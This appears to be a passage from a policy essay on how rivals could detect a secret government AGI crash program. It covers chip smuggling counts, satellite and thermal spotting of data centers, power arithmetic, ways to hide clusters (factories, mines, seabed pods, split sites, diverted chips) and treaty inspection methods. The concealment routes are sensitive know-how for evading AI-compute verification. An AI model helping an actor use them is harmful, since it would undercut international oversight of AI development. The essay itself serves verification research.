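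Smuggling makes the count less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. Nvidia's records would still show a sale to somebody, so an investigator could look for buyers who cannot say where their chips are. But smuggled chips are weak evidence of a crash program, because Chinese companies want them for ordinary business when American export controls limit what they can buy legally.

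Bloomberg found plans for chip purchases that could easily be mistaken for the start of a secret program. According to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, a summary of the story, the plans were for 39 data centers that would use about 115,000 restricted chips, with 70 percent of the processing capacity at one remote, state-owned site in Xinjiang. But Bloomberg found the plans in investment documents, tenders and official filings, where a secret program would be unlikely to appear. The Xinjiang site's planned 80,500 chips were also fewer than the roughly 100,000 that xAI had used to train Grok 3.

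China could avoid foreign sales records by using its own chips, but it would then need more electricity for the same amount of computing. That would make a program easier to spot by its power supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares data centers that each draw 400 megawatts. One filled with Huawei's CloudMatrix system could do only about half as much computing as one filled with the best American equipment.

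Rising chip sales are not a sign of a government decision either. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year. An order for 100,000 chips equals half a percent of a world stock of 20 million.

### Finding data centers from space

Once installed, the chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features its researchers look for together: rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators beside the buildings, and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images for newly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site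 in Indiana.

Epoch's analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated that the towers could remove 210 megawatts of heat. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Epoch expects its estimates of the power available for computing to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

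Mistakes can be much larger if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a power capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch put the figure at 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. That figure is not the chance that a secret data center would be in the catalogue, because most of the listed sites are in the United States and Epoch found many of them through company announcements, news reports and permits, which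 a secret project would avoid. The catalogue also misses many sites below 100 megawatts.

Commercial trackers watch even more places. SynMax, which sells construction forecasts, says in *How accurate is our data center forecasting* that it takes weekly satellite images of 886 campuses. But experts can disagree even about projects that nobody is hiding. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch expected Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach a gigawatt of computing power, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

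Companies need about two years to build a site that uses a gigawatt, which gives rivals plenty of warning. Smaller sites can go up much faster. Berg and Ho point out that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in just over four months. A rival that checked the area twice a year could have missed the entire construction. The site is also small, covering only 0.39 square kilometers by Epoch AI's measurements.

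Thermal images can help show when a finished building starts operating. The British company SatVu, which sells such images, says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that the change is often visible days or weeks before a public announcement. In December 2025 SatVu released an image, at a resolution of 3.5 meters, showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mining company's data center in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin machines and AI chips both produce heat, so heat can reveal that machines are running without showing which kind they are.

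### How much power a program would need

An H100 draws about 700 watts, and the rest of its server nearly doubles that. Berg and Ho use 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, so 100,000 chips need:

*100,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kilowatts ≈ 130 megawatts*

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the total nearer 150 megawatts, including the network equipment. Either load would require a large substation and a lot of cooling.

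Newer chips do the same computing with less power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used a rate of improvement of 1.6 times a year, which they took from Epoch AI. After three years the same computing would need:

*130 megawatts ÷ 1.6³ ≈ 32 megawatts*

That rate now looks too high. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* estimated that efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which includes data from September 2026, still gives roughly the same figure. At that rate, the computing would need about 47 megawatts after three years, about 50% more than the older rate implies.

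Satellites could probably find an undisguised site of either size. Koopmanschap and Barten place the limit of reliable detection at around 10 megawatts. A cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would fall below that after five and a half years at the faster rate, or seven and a half at the slower one, but only if the owner replaced the old chips with more efficient ones.

Better training methods could make a cluster small enough to escape detection much sooner than better chips alone would. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If chips also become 1.4 times as energy-efficient each year, the power needed would fall by a factor of 4.2 a year. A model that took 130 megawatts to train would take 31 megawatts a year later and about 7 megawatts the year after.

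But those figures apply to a fixed level of ability, and a crash program would try to get ahead of everyone else. Its competitors also benefit from better chips and methods, and they keep building larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, fifteen times the cluster in this example. A government that wanted to beat these companies with raw compute would need increasingly large and visible sites. It could instead use sites that get smaller and harder to see over time if it had much better methods or was content to reach today's abilities a few years late.

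### Ways to hide a data center

An ordinary factory is probably the easiest disguise for a separate building. Teague and colleagues note that trucks can bring in the equipment as normal freight and that workers would attract no attention. The building's power use is harder to explain, although aluminum smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors visit every smelter to make sure nobody has converted it into a data center. They also doubt that a large site could hide its connection to the grid, because burying transmission lines takes a long time and the digging would be visible from space.

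A mine or an excavated cavern would hide the building itself. The government could pass off the construction as mining or civil engineering, and technicians could still reach the machines for repairs. But the project would be slower and more expensive, and the heat would still have to escape through vents or into water.

A military base offers guards, restricted airspace and a ready excuse for keeping inspectors out, but it may attract suspicion anyway. The essay *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a huge command complex in the Chinese capital might conceal an AGI data center. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a government with a covert program would try to hide the evidence. There would also be no evidence if the program didn't exist. American scientists made the same mistake in 1942,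 when they took the lack of information about a German bomb as a sign of good security.

The seabed would be the hardest place to build. Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would fill 75 to 100 steel pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares. Seawater would cool them well, and the warming at the surface would be small:

*warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth of mixing)*

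In an unfavorable case for the builder, 200 megawatts of heat spreads through a section of current 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep, moving at 0.17 meters a second. Each cubic meter of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by one degree, so the water warms by about 0.3 degrees. Natural variation is at least that large, so satellites probably wouldn't detect the warming unless the water was very calm or shallow.

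Repairs would be a much bigger problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. The builders would also need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that can lay large power cables, and foreign observers can track those ships. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in a factory.

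A program could avoid the public grid by generating its own electricity, which would hide it from anyone reading electricity records but often not from satellites. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, which produce from tens to low hundreds of megawatts each. A government that used one would have to take it from the navy or build another. Gas turbines are easier to get, but they are also more visible. TechSpot reports that Epoch's researchers spotted the turbines xAI had installed across the state line in Mississippi to power Colossus 2.

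Splitting the chips among many small sites would make them harder to detect by satellite. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each work together on one training run. Each site needs only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. If the chips' energy efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, a site would need only about 2 megawatts after three years. Google had already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, but spreading out the chips would leave them waiting longer for data from other sites. The program would also need good connections, more buildings and more staff who might talk. Scher and Thiergart suppose that this might raise the cost by 30 percent, which a determined government could easily afford.

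The simplest option is to divert chips inside a data center that everyone already knows about. The building, the power lines and the heat would stay the same, so no satellite could detect the change. The main drawback is that the chips could no longer do that work for paying customers, and some of the operator's staff would have to know. Even at data centers it has studied closely, Epoch often does not know which companies use the chips or how many each one uses.

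### Telling one use from another

A new data center is therefore poor evidence of a government decision, even if an observer knows its exact size. Suppose a Chinese analyst finds another gigawatt site in Texas. He might expect to see one 99 percent of the time if America had a crash AGI program and 95 percent of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, compared with 35 in the earlier example of the Bitterfeld calcium.

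A hidden site would be more informative, because a company that wants customers has little reason to disguise its data center as a smelter. If an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance of finding such a site with a program and a 5 percent chance without one, the ratio is 6. That would raise a 5 percent estimate to 24 percent. It would go no higher because armies also hide computers, to protect them from attack or to run AI for intelligence work and weapons. (These figures are illustrative.)

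Failing to find a hidden site would be much weaker evidence, as with Bush's search for German plants in 1942. On the same figures, it would lower a 5 percent estimate only to about 4 percent.

Observers could learn more by checking what a known site produces. A commercial data center usually has customers, and a company that trains large models usually releases some of them. If a site with 100,000 chips ran at full power for a year and nobody could find a customer, a published model or a private owner, a secret state project would be a much more likely explanation. That project might still have a military aim narrower than AGI.

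### What monitoring and inspections could add

Inspectors could settle some of these questions if both governments agreed to let them in. Scher and colleagues say that anyone inside a large data center can see at once what it is. A visit would therefore expose a data center disguised as a smelter, but it would not show what the chips were computing.

Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check what an operator's chips have been used for. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, separate devices could read the data passing between them, and sensors could measure signs of activity such as power use. The operator would declare what it had run, and inspectors would repeat a sample of that work on a computer both sides trusted. They would then compare the total computing declared with what the chips could have done in the period covered.

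The accounting would need to be very accurate. For example, if inspectors could account for 95 percent of the chip time at a data center with 100,000 chips, the other 5 percent would equal 5,000 chips running continuously, as many as there are at one of the small sites in Scher and Thiergart's example.

Inspectors could also make forbidden work impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, since sending text requires little data, but it couldn't exchange the much larger quantities needed to join a big training run. They favor the idea because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and doesn't require inspectors to read a company's code.

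Even perfect monitoring would not reveal the government's intentions. It could prove that a cluster was training a very large model, but a company might train the same model for sale. The purpose would not matter under an agreement that banned all training above a certain size. Without such an agreement, an intelligence service would still need contracts, budgets or a source with inside knowledge to find out who ordered the work.

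### Where the verification studies disagree

The studies agree that satellites work best on large sites but differ on how much to trust satellites. This table compares ratings by Scher and colleagues in 2025 with those by Koopmanschap and Barten in 2026, who separately considered cases where the owner tries to hide the site. The power figures follow from the 130-megawatt example.

| Computing at one site, in H100s | Power | Satellites, 2025 rating | Satellites, 2026 rating, site not hidden | Satellites, 2026 rating, site hidden |
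|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Very useful | Work | Work in part |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Very useful | Work | Fail |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Somewhat useful | Fail | Fail |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Not rated useful | Fail | Fail |

The later ratings are more convincing when the government is hostile, since it would certainly try to hide. But their limit of about 10,000 H100s rests on one test of a computer program that looked for data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

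Electricity records are similarly less useful for finding small clusters than large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough that investigators could check them all. But a cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those businesses. Scher and colleagues likewise rate power monitoring as very useful for international checks on clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, but not for smaller ones.

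Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments should concentrate on tracking chips instead of looking for buildings. They thought a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips if it could get them. They rated a register of chips and their owners as highly feasible within a year, but thought tamper-resistant devices to monitor what chips do would take two to five years. These ratings, which they call very optimistic, assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their main methods. They think the technical methods could eventually work, but many of them have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

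Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking which method of tracking chips would fail first as dangerous AI came to need less compute. Finding hidden chips would become impossible much sooner than monitoring known chips or having the few advanced factories report every new one. A register started today would therefore miss smuggled chips that were already in use.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about closing that gap. Under their proposed agreement, governments would locate all clusters larger than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days. They would take two years to find the rest, down to clusters of 16 chips. Satellites are little help in finding the smaller clusters, so the plan relies on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

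Inspectors would need to find such small clusters because the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which 100 H100s could reach in 117 days. A government looking for a rival's crash program has an easier task, at least for now. The national project that Berg and Ho describe would use about 200,000 times as much computing as that limit, and the chips it required could not fit into a few unmarked buildings. If a few thousand chips became enough to build AGI, a rival could hide them in an ordinary office block.
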